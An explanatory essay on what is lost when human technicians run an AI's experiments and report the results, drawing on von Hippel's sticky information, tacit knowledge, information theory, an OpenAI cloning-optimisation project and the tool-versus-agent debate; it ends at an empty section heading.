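# What is lost when humans run an AI's queries and experiments and report back: sticky information and tacit context

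## Sticky information, tacit knowledge and the human relay

An AI system can recommend a query, test or experiment that it cannot carry out. A person, the executor, then does the work, observes the result and reports it to the AI, which suggests the next step. This loop is a human relay, and much AI-assisted science depends on it. *auto-psych* (2026), which presents a system for automating discovery in cognitive science, points out that elsewhere scientists still have to carry out the experiments, which limits the loop's speed.

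Having a person run an AI's queries and experiments causes delay. Less obviously, much of what that person sees, does and knows is hard to pass on. Economists call such information "sticky". Some people would have the AI observe for itself, others would keep the person and make the reports fuller, and others hold that the person contributes knowledge the AI lacks, which would be lost if the person were removed.

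### One pass through the loop

A routine job in molecular biology is to join two pieces of DNA and put the product into bacteria, which then grow into colonies on a plate. Suppose the AI recommends adding one more enzyme to the mix and holding the tube at 37 °C for half an hour. A technician does this, finds the plate almost bare the next morning, and types "it failed".

The loop has four steps: instruction, execution, observation and report. Written instructions for a bench procedure leave a good deal open, such as how hard to mix, how long the tube may stand between steps and which batch of cells to use. The technician fills those gaps from habit. She also changes things during execution, because the heating block is busy and the tube has to wait ten minutes on the bench. She sees the bare plate but may have missed the odd clump at the bottom of the tube the day before, and she writes a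 report of only two words.

Those two words could equally describe a useless enzyme, a good enzyme left out of the freezer over a weekend, cells that died from rough handling, or a plate with the wrong antibiotic. Each calls for a different next experiment, and an AI with no other information may well drop a correct idea.

Information goes missing from this loop in four ways:

- The executor departs from the instruction without saying so. The tube waited ten minutes, and the AI reads the result as coming from a test that nobody ran.
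- The executor does not notice something, like the clump in the tube.
- The executor notices something and leaves it out, because it seemed irrelevant or embarrassing, or because typing is a chore.
- The executor compresses. "It failed" stands in for eleven colonies, nine of them crowded at one edge of the plate.

When a technician departs from the AI's protocol without saying so, the loss begins as an outbound one, between the AI's advice and what she does. Inbound losses occur on the way back to the AI, when she fails to notice something, leaves it out or compresses it. These losses need different remedies. A follow-up question can recover what she saw but did not mention, but not what she never saw, which a camera over the bench might capture. If she departs from the protocol out of habit, she may not realize it, and can honestly say that she followed it.

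Compression is a special case because it is often what everybody wants. If the question is how many colonies grew, nobody needs the position of each one. The technician's summary shortens a raw record made up of the photograph of the plate, the heating block's temperature log and any video of the bench. A good summary leaves out only what is irrelevant to the question, which is easy when the question is fixed but hard when the experiment has just gone wrong for unknown reasons.

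### A relay that worked

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a real relay, which the company set up with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio to improve a standard procedure for joining DNA. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants of the procedure. Scientists ran them and compared the colony counts with those from the unmodified procedure, and the data on the best performers went into the prompt for the next round. The scientists answered clarifying questions but otherwise added nothing of their own. By the end, the full modified procedure yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the original from the same amount of DNA.

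So a relay that sends back little more than a number can work, at least on a problem that OpenAI picked partly because it had one clear number to improve. But most of the headline gain came from a step where the model received no results. That step, getting the DNA into the bacteria, improved 36-fold after a single round of 13 proposals. Joining the DNA improved 2.6-fold over five rounds with feedback, which took 44 reactions in all.

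The numbers that did reach GPT-5 were also less reliable than they looked. The first screen measured each variant once, and when the scientists retested the top eight reactions, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI notes that many of the high performers belonged to a family of reactions that seems sensitive to small variations in cell state or in how the DNA was handled afterwards, so one strong outlier could carry the whole family into later rounds. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any notes on cell state or handling in the data GPT-5 received. A short note might have helped the model discount a fluke, if anyone at the bench had noticed the variation.

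### Why information sticks

Economic theory long treated information as cheap to move once somebody has it. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the MIT Sloan School of Management, coined the term "sticky" for the many cases where that is false. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defined the stickiness of a unit of information as the extra expenditure needed to move it to a specified place "in a form usable by a given information seeker". (Macroeconomists use "sticky information" for something else, the theory of Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis that people update what they know about the economy only now and then.)

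The definition deliberately ignores causes. Von Hippel (1998), in *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information*, gives the example of information that costs $100,000 to transfer. It is equally sticky whether the cost arises because the information is hard to put into words, because the receiver has trouble absorbing it, or because its owner demands a $100,000 licence fee. The causes fall into three groups: the nature of the information, its amount, and the attributes of the people or organisations at either end.

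Tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words, falls under the nature of the information. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, who argued in 1958 that skilled people follow rules they do not know as rules. In his example, a swimmer stays afloat partly because she never fully empties her lungs when she breathes out, but she probably could not explain this. Polanyi thought that this kind of skill passes only by example from master to apprentice, which von Hippel counts as a relatively costly way to transfer information.

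Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a group at Moscow State University that measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after a push. Western laboratories could not reproduce the group's long vibration times for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was finding a support for the crystal that absorbs no energy, and Collins attributes the failures partly to missing tacit knowledge.

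The OpenAI project contains a smaller and more ambiguous example. A laboratory robot ran the same cloning protocols as the human scientists and got about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI lists the "nuances of manual cell handling" among the things to improve, but also the precision of liquid handling and the calibration of temperature, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to human skill. GPT-5 could still have learned from the robot's results how much better the improved protocol was than the standard one. The improvement was 2.39-fold when humans ran the protocols and 2.13-fold when the robot did. The humans' and the robot's results were each compared with their own baseline, so most of the effect of handling cancelled out.

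Tacit knowledge gets most of the attention, but von Hippel, in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, calls it a subset of sticky information. Much information is easy to put into words but still hard to transfer because there is so much of it. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on why it is hard to copy someone else's gravity-wave detector: perhaps the way the builder glued his transducers is critical, and he forgets to mention that the technician always sets a copy of the journal *Physical Review* on top of them as a weight. The builder could have explained this in one sentence. But a laboratory holds thousands of facts of that size, and nobody knows beforehand which of them will matter, so to be safe he would have to send them all.

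This second cause is arguably the harder one for a human relay to deal with. An executor who suspects that she has a knack can at least say so, but one who knows many mundane facts has no reason to pick out the one that matters, particularly when she lacks the AI's theory of the experiment, which might have helped her see where to look.

The remaining causes of stickiness are attributes of the sender and receiver. Von Hippel's example is an artist who wants to make pictures with fractals and receives a program written for mathematicians. The program is complete and cost almost nothing to transfer, but the artist can't use it until someone rewrites it or the artist learns the mathematics. Firms likewise can absorb outside technology only if they already know something related.

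Stickiness therefore depends on the receiver, so nobody can permanently sort laboratory information into sticky and non-sticky. "The cells looked tired" may be a full report to a colleague who has worked with the same cells for years, but tell an AI that has never seen them almost nothing. A photograph of the plate takes one tap to send and may be very useful to a model that reads images, but it is useless to one that reads only text. A better receiver makes some information easier to transfer without any change by the sender, but it doesn't help with an observation that nobody passed on.

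Social contact can also change what people can put into words. Collins (2001) sorts unspoken knowledge by what it takes to bring it out. Some stays hidden because the two parties attend to different things, or because showing is easier than telling, and contact in person brings it out. Scientists also have knowledge they are unaware of, which they can state only once the science has advanced enough to identify it. A relay that runs on typed messages offers little of the personal contact Collins describes.

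### What transfer costs, and what firms do about it

The best-known measurement suggests that information does not stick mainly because people guard it. Teece (1977), in *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms*, added up the resources that firms spent on moving a manufacturing technology from plants in one country to plants in another. Von Hippel, who counts this among the studies in which both sides cooperated fully, reports that transfer took between 2 and 59 percent of total project costs across 26 projects, with an average of 19 percent.

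Teece left out the knowledge embodied in machinery, blueprints and technical specifications, so the 19 percent is the cost of transferring everything else, such as methods of organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedures. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that a good written protocol is enough. It doesn't estimate how much a scientist leaves out when typing a result to an AI, because moving a factory's know-how is a far larger job and the figures record what firms paid to transfer knowledge, not what failed to arrive. The thirtyfold spread is perhaps the more useful finding, since it makes the average a poor guide to any particular transfer.

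Von Hippel proposed that people who solve technical problems respond to such costs in four patterns:

- When the sticky information sits in one place, the problem solving tends to move there.
- When it sits in several places, the work shuttles between them, as when engineers drove back and forth between a plant and a development laboratory to diagnose failing machines.
- When shuttling costs too much, people divide the problem into parts that each draw on the information at one place.
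- Or they invest in "unsticking", which means spending in advance to make the information cheaper to transfer.

The human relay is a case of shuttling in which the people stay put and only messages travel. According to von Hippel, shuttling saves money only if the intermediate result being sent is less sticky than the information behind it. An artist who needs a particular green paint cannot hand over the whole creative process that led to it, but can specify the exact hue and luminance, and the manufacturer can send back the paint without explaining the chemistry. A colony count also meets this condition. "It failed" is just as easy to send, but it leaves out the reasons for the failure, which the AI needs and which are still at the bench.

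### Tools, agents and oracles

The relay is also central to an older argument about what kind of AI to build. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation that later became MIRI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents* gives both his definitions. A tool AI uses existing data to calculate which action would do best on some measure, then summarises the calculation for its user. An agent AI makes the same calculation and executes the action. An oracle is similar to a tool. *Thinking inside the box* defines it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Tools and oracles appeal to people concerned about safety because any action on their advice has to go through a person.

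Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks the human relay will not last. His economic argument is that a process runs only as fast as its slowest step, so if a person accounts for half the delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because some data points are far more informative than others, and a system that can seek those out will learn better than one that takes what it is given. He adds what he calls a trivial proof that, with enough data and a long enough horizon, an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool.

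Practice in software has come to fit his view. The coding agents that the developer Simon Willison describes in 2026 write and run code, so they get the error messages directly. Practice in laboratories is more mixed. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, some systems have physically run multistep chemical syntheses, while others only help to design gene-editing experiments. In another project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, which used robots to run the experiments and sent the data straight back to the model.

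An AI that makes recommendations through a human relay does not fit either definition well. Karnofsky's tool works from an existing data set, whereas a relay's data set grows with every report. The AI chooses the next experiment, so it already has some of what Gwern says a tool lacks, but it can't observe the outcome directly. If little information is lost in reporting, a tool with a diligent executor can learn nearly everything an agent would, only later, and keeping a person in charge mostly adds delay. If much is lost, the tool also learns less from each experiment, and choosing better experiments will only partly make up for that.

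Gwern's proof doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. It compares the same AI with and without the power to act, but leaves out the person the agent would replace. That person might be a technician who knows that this batch of enzyme has been unreliable since March, and she would work with the tool but not with the agent.

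## The case for letting the AI observe for itself

If information is lost when a person reports a result, one remedy is to give the AI the camera feed, instrument files and temperature log directly, and perhaps control of the equipment as well. Access to the data doesn't require control, since an AI can watch a bench without being able to operate anything on it. Most arguments for direct access support only observation, but Gwern's also supports letting the AI act.

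### Choosing the next observation

Gwern expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, as well as faster, because they can choose their own data. Once a model predicts well under one combination of conditions, it learns almost nothing from more samples of those conditions, but it may learn a lot from a single sample from an unexplored region. In "active learning", a model requests the examples it would learn most from. On one toy problem that Gwern cites, this cuts the number of examples needed to reduce error to ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

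Suppose the AI wants to find the temperature above which an enzyme stops working, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand runs. If the AI always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, each run halves that range, and about ten runs are enough. Real experiments rarely allow such clean halving, but Gwern points to gains there too. Organisers who analyse a trial's data as it arrives can often stop at a fraction of the usual sample size, and a design that concentrates on the quantities that prove hard to estimate can beat an even split of effort by 50 percent or more.

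An AI working through a human relay can still have much of this advantage. The halving search needs only one word per run, "worked" or "failed", which a technician can type. In OpenAI's cloning project, GPT-5 likewise used one round's colony counts to choose the next round's variants. Gwern also mentions a result from queueing theory that nearly all the benefit of having more queues comes from having two to choose between instead of one. Experiments may not behave like queues, but if they do, an AI that picks the experiments and is told the outcomes already gets most of the benefit.

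The search is fragile, though, because each step relies on every answer before it. If each report is right 95 percent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 percent of the time. If one tube stands too long and is wrongly reported as "failed", the rest of the search can go into the wrong half of the range. The AI can repeat runs to catch such errors, but then it saves fewer runs overall. So an AI that chooses its experiments well depends more on each report than one that runs a thousand at random, where a few bad reports would have little effect.

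A relay also gives the AI little choice within an experiment. Someone watching a reaction can look harder at an odd patch, wait another ten minutes or draw a sample early. An AI that hears about the reaction the next morning can only choose the next experiment. Gwern argues that learning becomes more efficient at every level where such choices are possible, including within neural networks that select which parts of an input to examine and how long to go on computing.

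Gwern also thinks that data gathered by people has gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained on their records has no examples of the situations those mistakes lead to, and it extrapolates badly when it reaches them. An executor can leave the same kind of gap by toning down the AI's stranger suggestions without saying so. His best example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman only by playing itself, which took it to positions that were not in its human data. But a Go program can see the whole board without any effort and play as many games as its owners will pay for, while an AI in a laboratory can't observe everything so easily or repeat experiments so freely.

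Gwern's proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool relies on the agent having all the tool's options and more. The proof also assumes enough data and a long enough horizon, and these conditions matter more at a lab bench than in software. The agent needs the data to learn where acting doesn't help, and it needs the long horizon so that later gains can make up for what it loses while exploring. With only twenty runs it might have neither, because it could use most of them finding out which of its actions are useful. Gwern concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need more data than simpler ones, and he bases his claim on how well they eventually perform.

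### What a report can carry

The second argument comes from information theory and doesn't depend on the AI taking any action. Let X be the cause of a failed experiment, Y what there was to observe, and Z the executor's report. Suppose that the report depends on the cause only by way of the observation, so that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

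Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, the report carries no more information about the cause than the observation did.

The proof is short. There are two ways to break up the information that Y and Z together carry about X:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information about X that the report would add for someone who already had the observation, and it is zero by assumption. That leaves I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

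That last term is exactly the inbound loss, which is what the AI could still learn about the cause from the observation after reading the report. It is zero whenever the report keeps everything that bears on X, however much else it drops. For example, a colony count may preserve all the information about which of two protocols gives more colonies but almost none about why one of them failed.

Bits are an awkward measure of what people care about, because only some bits change a decision. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared signals by their usefulness for decisions. A signal Z is a garbling of another signal Y if someone could produce Z from Y by adding noise or dropping detail, without any new information about the question. Blackwell showed that no decision-maker does better with Z than with Y, whatever the stakes and whatever she believed beforehand, because anyone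 who has Y could garble it herself and then do what she would have done with Z.

Blackwell also proved the converse. If Z is not a garbling of Y, Z is the better signal for at least one decision. People who cite the theorem in favour of raw data tend to need only the first half, but the second half means that a human report is more useful than the raw data for at least one decision if it is not a garbling of that data.

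When the report is a garbling, the limit still applies to a more capable AI. It may interpret the technician's two words better than a weaker model would, but it can't extract information from them that she didn't include.

### The cloudy mixture

In this made-up example, a reaction fails from either cause A or cause B, which are equally likely. The mixture turns cloudy in 90 percent of A cases and 10 percent of B cases. The AI has to name the cause to choose the next experiment.

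| What the AI receives | How often it picks the right cause | Information about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "It failed" | 50% | 0 bits |
| "It failed", with cloudiness mentioned half the times it occurs | 70% | 0.17 bits |
| The raw observation | 90% | 0.53 bits |

An AI that is told only "it failed" has to guess between A and B. If it gets the raw observation, it picks A when the mixture is cloudy and B when the mixture is clear, and is right nine times in ten.

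In the middle row, the executor mentions cloudiness half the times it occurs, so her reports mention it in 45 percent of A cases and 5 percent of B cases. The AI's best policy is to pick A when she mentions it and B when she doesn't. This is right in 45 percent of A cases and 95 percent of B cases, which averages to 70 percent. Her reports recover half of the lost accuracy but only about a third of the lost information.

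This is because her silence is ambiguous. The mixture may have been clear, or it may have been cloudy and she left that out. After a silent report, the true probability of cause B is about 63 percent. An AI that takes silence to mean "clear" will put it at 90 percent. It still picks B and is right just as often, but it is much too confident and may skip a check it should have run. An AI that treats silence as no evidence guesses at random in three-quarters of cases and is right only 60 percent of the time overall. To reach 70 percent and know how far to trust its answer, the AI has to know how often this particular executor leaves things out.

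The numbers also depend on the decision that follows. If the right response to both causes is to try again with fresh reagents, the two-word report is as useful as the raw observation, because knowing the cause wouldn't change the AI's recommendation.

An AI that can't observe for itself can still ask questions. Asking "Was the mixture cloudy?" raises its accuracy from 70 percent to 90, but only if the AI thinks of the question and the evidence still exists. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the AI gets the full observation in a quarter of cases, and its overall accuracy rises to only 75 percent.

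Both conditions are easy to take for granted because the example has only one clue and has already named it. After a real failure, the AI might ask about colour, smell, the order of mixing, the age of the buffer or who else had used the centrifuge. Meanwhile, the cloudiness settles, someone throws the tube away, and the technician runs four more reactions that look much the same. A photograph would preserve the evidence until the AI thought of the question. If the AI asks an open question such as "did you notice anything odd?", it doesn't have to guess the clue, but the technician will mention the cloudiness only if it struck her as odd.

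### Faults that engineers had to see

How often is the decisive detail something nobody would have thought to ask about or report? Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, traced 27 problems that arose after a large electronics manufacturer installed two kinds of new machine in its factories. One machine inspected the solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the boards. Technicians in the plant ran the machines and noticed the faults. The engineers responsible for the design worked in laboratories two to three hours away by car and heard about each fault from the technicians, much as an AI hears about results from the people who run its experiments.

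The engineers could understand the problem from the descriptions alone in only 2 of the 27 cases; in the others, they needed some direct visual inspection. They moved their work between laboratory and plant 61 times in all, an average of about two moves per problem. The number of moves ranged from 0 to 7 and was three or more in 40 percent of cases.

Tyre and von Hippel checked whether the engineers made these visits only to talk face to face, since a better conversation might then have replaced the trip. Discussion that developed a shared understanding of the problem was significant in only 8 of the 61 visits, and in 2 of the 35 visits to the plant. In the rest, the engineers had come to watch the machines, run tests and handle the equipment. This is the study's most useful evidence for direct observation, because it separates being at the site from talking to the people there.

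In one case, the component placer was "drifting", and parts gradually moved out of position. The engineer tried to diagnose this by telephone and concluded that the users must be programming the machine incorrectly. They assured him they were following his instructions, and he got no further by telephone. When he finally went to the plant, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose.

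The users could have checked the screws in a moment, but the engineer didn't ask them to because he had sealed the screws with an adhesive and assumed they were tight. The users didn't mention the screws because the machine was new to them and they didn't know how its screws should look. As the engineer put it, "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data". The users followed the placement of parts to within a thousandth of an inch, but to the engineer "it's not placing right" could mean any of hundreds of faults.

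An AI in a relay seems to face the same difficulty. The AI knows the theory behind the experiment, the executor sees the experiment, and recognising a clue takes both. Asking the executor works when the AI can predict the clue from its theory. The engineer could recognise the loose screws as a clue but could not have predicted them.

Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, asked why the designers had not foreseen the same 27 problems. They count 22 as true surprises. In one, the placer's camera, which located metal patterns on each board, sometimes failed in the factory because some boards were light yellow. Factory staff had always known that board colour varied, but the samples they had sent to the laboratory happened to be green. The engineers never asked about colour, and the staff never mentioned it because they didn't know it would interest anyone.

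A longer questionnaire might have caught the yellow boards, but it would have had to be very long, because a circuit board has a shape, a weight, a flexibility, a resonant frequency and a chemical composition, any of which could in principle interfere with a machine. The colour became relevant only when the engineers decided, during development, to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only when they chose a camera and lighting that could not pick out metal against it. In another 7 of the 22 cases, the information did not exist when the engineers designed the machine, because people in the factory changed something later. In one of these, engineers elsewhere on the line made a plastic coating slightly thinner for their own reasons, and the inspection machine's laser began to read the layers underneath.

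Von Hippel notes that no single item that helped to diagnose a fault was very expensive to send from plant to laboratory. But avoiding the trips would have meant sending effectively the entire factory environment, so it was cheaper to drive. The comparison may be different for an AI, because a camera and a network connection can let it observe the bench all day without leaving the laboratory.

The same thing happens between scientists. *The Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1975) examined how physicists replicate one another's experiments, and one interviewee described the technician laying a copy of *Physical Review* on the freshly glued transducers. A visitor in the room would have seen the journal without having to ask, but only while the glue was drying, since the finished detector shows no trace of the journal. A continuous recording is more likely to reveal such a detail than a visit, and much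 more likely than a question asked a month later.

### How far the field evidence goes

The 27 problems come from two machines at one company, and the evidence comes mainly from later interviews, backed by logbooks and plant records. The sample also leaves out any fault that users never noticed. Users at the time had telephone and email but not live video. Some trips might have been unnecessary if the engineer could have watched while a technician walked round the machine with a video camera, though the engineer could have noticed a sealed screw only if the camera showed it.

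Being on site was often not enough, either. In the case with seven moves, readings from the inspection machine drifted along one axis because a coupling inside the machine was worn. The engineer knew how to take the machine apart and recognise wear, yet she went to the plant twice and ran tests there without finding the cause. She suspected the coupling only when she re-examined the results in her laboratory, and she then had to go back and dismantle the machine to confirm it. A fixed camera would have shown the loose screws but not the worn coupling. To find the coupling, someone had to form a hypothesis and then open the machine, which favours Gwern's agent over an AI that only watches.

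A firmer limit is that an AI with the complete raw record could still fail to see what the facts in it imply. In 10 of the 22 surprises in von Hippel and Tyre's study, the designers already had the relevant information in their laboratory and missed its importance. For instance, they knew that each component would land on a mound of solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape instead to avoid the rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid off the sides of the mounds. Only 5 of the surprises came from information that existed in the factory but had not been passed on to the designers.

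Collins describes a deeper problem, which he later named the experimenter's regress. When a scientist's result fails to replicate, he can reply that the second team did the experiment badly. This is hard to refute, because the only direct test of whether someone has carried out a skilled procedure properly is whether it gives the right result, and in a live controversy the two sides disagree about what the right result is. An AI that is told "it failed" faces a version of this problem, because either the idea was wrong or the technician did the experiment badly. A camera would help where everybody agrees on what good execution looks like. For example, it could show that a tube was left out of the freezer. At the frontier of research, people may not know this yet, and the AI could watch all of the work and still be unable to tell whether it was done properly.

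### Replacing the person

The data processing inequality applies only if the report depends on the cause solely through the observation, so that the executor adds nothing from outside it. Executors often do add something. Suppose that cause A in the cloudy-mixture example is a spoiled reagent, and that the technician has used the same bottle all month and can tell with 95 percent accuracy whether it has gone off. She writes "failed, probably the reagent" or "failed, but the reagent's fine". An AI that believes her picks the right cause 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for an AI with perfect footage of the tube. Her report carries 0.71 bits of information about the cause, and the footage carries 0.53.

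This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem. Her report is not a garbling of the footage, so the second half of the theorem implies that the report is the better signal for some decision, and this is one. The inequality still applies to a longer chain, in which the cause leads to the observation together with everything she knows, and those lead to her report. An AI that had both the observation and her knowledge would do at least as well as one that had only the report.

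In this example, having both clues would help the AI see which failures deserve a second look. If the clues are independent given the cause, the AI would still pick correctly 95 percent of the time, since it should side with the technician whenever they conflict. But they conflict in 14 percent of failures, and in those she is right only about 68 percent of the time.

The superset argument has a similar gap, since an agent may not be able to do everything that the tool and a technician can do together. It may lack the senses that let her smell a solvent that should have evaporated, feel that a cap was loose or hear a centrifuge running out of balance. But the camera records the overnight hours when she is at home. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them, and which is better depends on the experiment.

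She may also have skills that the agent lacks. The engineers in Tyre and von Hippel's study could go and see for themselves, but they could not run the production process or judge the finished boards. Many of their more sophisticated experiments depended on users who could. Some economists would go further and move the decision to the person who has the information.

Gwern would probably answer that such advantages don't last. He describes "advanced chess", in which human players team up with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves and the program checked for blunders. By around 2007, on his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even slips of the mouse. This is a fair warning about human judgement but weaker evidence about observation, because a chess program already has the complete position and the player beside it has nothing further to report. In a laboratory,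 the AI would have to match the technician's judgement and also detect whatever she detects. Its ability to detect those things depends on which sensors are installed and how well it can interpret their output.

The superset reasoning does work if the laboratory adds the sensors and keeps the technician. That arrangement can do whatever the old relay did, and the AI can ignore the camera when it doesn't help, subject to the same conditions about data and horizon. But the experiment still moves at the technician's pace, which is the delay Gwern objects to, and the laboratory has to pay for both the technician and the equipment.

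## The case for keeping the human relay and sending fuller reports

A technician who types "it failed" could have added that eleven colonies grew, mostly at the edge of the plate, and that the tube sat on the bench for ten minutes. She could also have attached a photograph. On this view, the AI lacks information because the reports are poor, and fuller reports can recover most of it while the technician keeps doing the work.

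Von Hippel's theory supports keeping the human relay up to a point. He defines stickiness as the cost of transferring information, which a laboratory can either pay or reduce by arranging its work so that less information has to travel. One of his four patterns, moving the problem solving to where the information is, fits better with letting the AI observe for itself. The other three are shuttling between sites, dividing the problem and making information less sticky, and a laboratory can use any of them without replacing the technician.

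### Five versions of a cake

A frozen cake is well suited to shuttling back and forth because, like the artist's order for green paint, it is much less sticky than the knowledge that goes into it. Von Hippel takes this example from Kristensen's study of Danish food producers. A British retail chain asked a Danish bakery to develop a frozen, unbaked cake for a kind of social gathering that Danes don't hold. The bakery sent several prototypes, and the chain's staff baked, smelled and tasted them and sent back comments. The bakery then used its knowledge of baking and of its local raw materials to adjust the recipes. It took five rounds of revision over three months to produce a satisfactory cake. Over 40 percent of the 103 producers in the study had developed at least one product like this in the previous two years.

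The chain never had to explain British taste to the bakery or learn about baking from it. The tasters only had to recognise what was wrong with the cake in front of them, which is much easier than specifying the right cake in advance. Software developers came to rely on the same difference. In the traditional method, analysts agreed a written specification with the users, then worked alone for six months to two years or more, and often delivered something the customer didn't want. In rapid prototyping, users get a rough working version within weeks, try it on their own data and ask for changes. Von Hippel cites case studies and experiments in which this method cost less and met users' needs better.

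For a human relay, this suggests that more rounds can partly make up for thin reports. If a misunderstanding can be fixed by baking one more cake, the comments don't have to be complete. They still have to be informative, since "not quite right" would have left the bakery to guess whether the problem was the sugar, the texture or the size. The bakery could also taste its own cakes while it read the comments, whereas an AI that sends out a protocol has nothing comparable to check the report against.

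### Dividing the problem

When rounds are slow or expensive, people can divide the problem so that less has to pass between the sites. Von Hippel imagines two firms designing an aircraft together. If one designs the body and the other the engine, they can work separately much of the time. But if one designs the front half of the body and engine and the other designs the back half, almost any decision about the shape of one half forces changes to the other.

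His real example is the custom computer chip. The customer knew what the circuit had to do, and the manufacturer knew what its factory could make. Traditionally, the customer described the circuit, the manufacturer's specialist designed it, and the manufacturer built an expensive prototype. The customer then tested the prototype and usually found faults in the chip or in the original description, so the process began again.

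Manufacturers later produced standard wafers of unconnected circuit elements and gave customers design software that accounted for the factory's limits. Customers could then design the connections, simulate the circuit and correct their mistakes on a computer, and send the design to the manufacturer only once it worked.

A laboratory can divide its work with an AI in a similar way. The AI decides what goes into the tube, for how long and at what temperature, while the technician handles the tubes, judges whether the cells are healthy and repeats any run she knows she botched. She doesn't need to tell the AI how she handles the tubes as long as her handling affects every variant alike.

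In OpenAI's cloning project this was roughly true, because the scientists measured each variant against the unmodified procedure. It was less true of the family of reactions that seemed sensitive to cell state and handling. A high count in those reactions could result from the AI's idea or from how someone had treated the tube, so the division of work separated parts of the problem that depended on each other, as it does when two firms design the front and back of an aircraft.

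### When unsticking pays

Unsticking information takes effort at the start and saves effort each time somebody transfers it. If it takes effort F and saves c per transfer, it is worthwhile once the number of transfers, n, is greater than F/c. Suppose a laboratory spends six hours designing a reporting template for a routine test, and each completed template saves ten minutes of messages. The laboratory recovers the six hours after 36 reports. If it runs the test every working day, that takes about seven weeks, but a laboratory that will run the test only twice should write a longer message instead.

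This makes unsticking information most worthwhile for routine work. The first attempts at a new kind of experiment are most likely to produce something odd, but nobody has yet had a reason to build a template for them. A camera is more flexible, so the laboratory can spread its cost over many different experiments.

Von Hippel also drew a conclusion that counts against sending more from the bench to the AI. If a manufacturer's knowledge is needed for n customers' problems, while each customer's knowledge is needed only for its own, the total incentive to unstick the manufacturer's knowledge is n times the incentive to unstick any one customer's. Problem solving then tends to move to the customer, as it did with chips. An AI is in the manufacturer's position because its knowledge of molecular biology is useful in every laboratory, whereas the condition of one technician's cells matters only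 in hers. By this reasoning, the laboratory should bring the AI's knowledge to the bench in a form the technician can use, and let her solve more of the problem there.

The usual argument for giving problems to specialists is that people who solve many problems of one type get better at it. *Economics of Product Development by Users* (von Hippel, 1998) accepts that they do, but argues that the costs of transferring local information and of getting someone else to act in one's interest count against handing problems to specialists.

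The comparison with chips has a weakness, though, because a laboratory's information also becomes less sticky when the receiver improves. A model that has learned to interpret video of bench work can do so for every laboratory with a camera, so the developer can spread the cost of training over a very large number of laboratories, even though each one's video is unique.

### A thin report that was enough

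OpenAI's project with Red Queen Bio succeeded with deliberately sparse reports, which contained little more than colony counts. Every round used the same standard prompt, and the scientists contributed no ideas, because OpenAI wanted to be able to credit any new mechanism to the model. The scientists influenced the order of the work only by postponing reactions that needed reagents they didn't have on hand.

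The reasons OpenAI gives for choosing this problem largely explain why such thin reports sufficed. The goal was to increase one quantity, so a single number could convey most of the information the model needed. Each cycle took one to two days, so a wrong turn wasted little time. The reaction also had known components in controlled amounts, unlike a system built on living cells, so there were fewer ways for the tube's contents to differ from what GPT-5 assumed. Von Hippel predicted that people would tend to choose problems with low transfer costs, and OpenAI, which wanted a clean test, did so. The success is therefore weak evidence about experiments whose results can't be summarized in a single number.

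Nor did the headline result depend on the thin reports alone. The scientists confirmed the 79-fold gain in three independent experiments and checked the clones by sequencing their DNA. (Multiplying the separate gains of 2.6-fold and 36-fold would give about 94-fold, so the two improvements combined fairly well.)

Relying on single measurements during the loop, however, made the reports predictably misleading. Suppose nine variants are equally good and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 percent. On average, the best of the nine will look about 45 percent better than it is. If the next prompt contains only the best results, the model mostly learns which measurements happened to come out high. Measuring every variant three times would cut the exaggeration to about 26 percent but triple the work. Retesting only the top two or three would take less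 work, and the new measurements wouldn't be biased by the original selection.

Many of the effects shrank on retesting, but the strongest reaction to survive, from the fifth round, performed as well as it had the first time. So the loop found a real improvement, although GPT-5 may have spent part of the earlier rounds building on flukes. OpenAI also says that the fixed prompts made the system keep exploring new ideas and limited its ability to refine the good ones.

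A fuller report would have helped with some of this. As OpenAI describes the loop, only the top results went forward, so GPT-5 apparently didn't learn which of its ideas had done badly. The laboratory had already recorded the counts for those ideas, and sending all of them would have taken almost no extra work.

The handling-sensitive reactions are harder to address with fuller reports. OpenAI hypothesizes that much of the DNA entered the bacteria only partly joined and relied on the cells' own repair to finish joining it, which made the results highly variable. A scientist at the bench can't see that happening, so even the most careful notes would have left it out. Only repeated measurements would have shown how unreliable the first number was.

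### The robot's missing colonies

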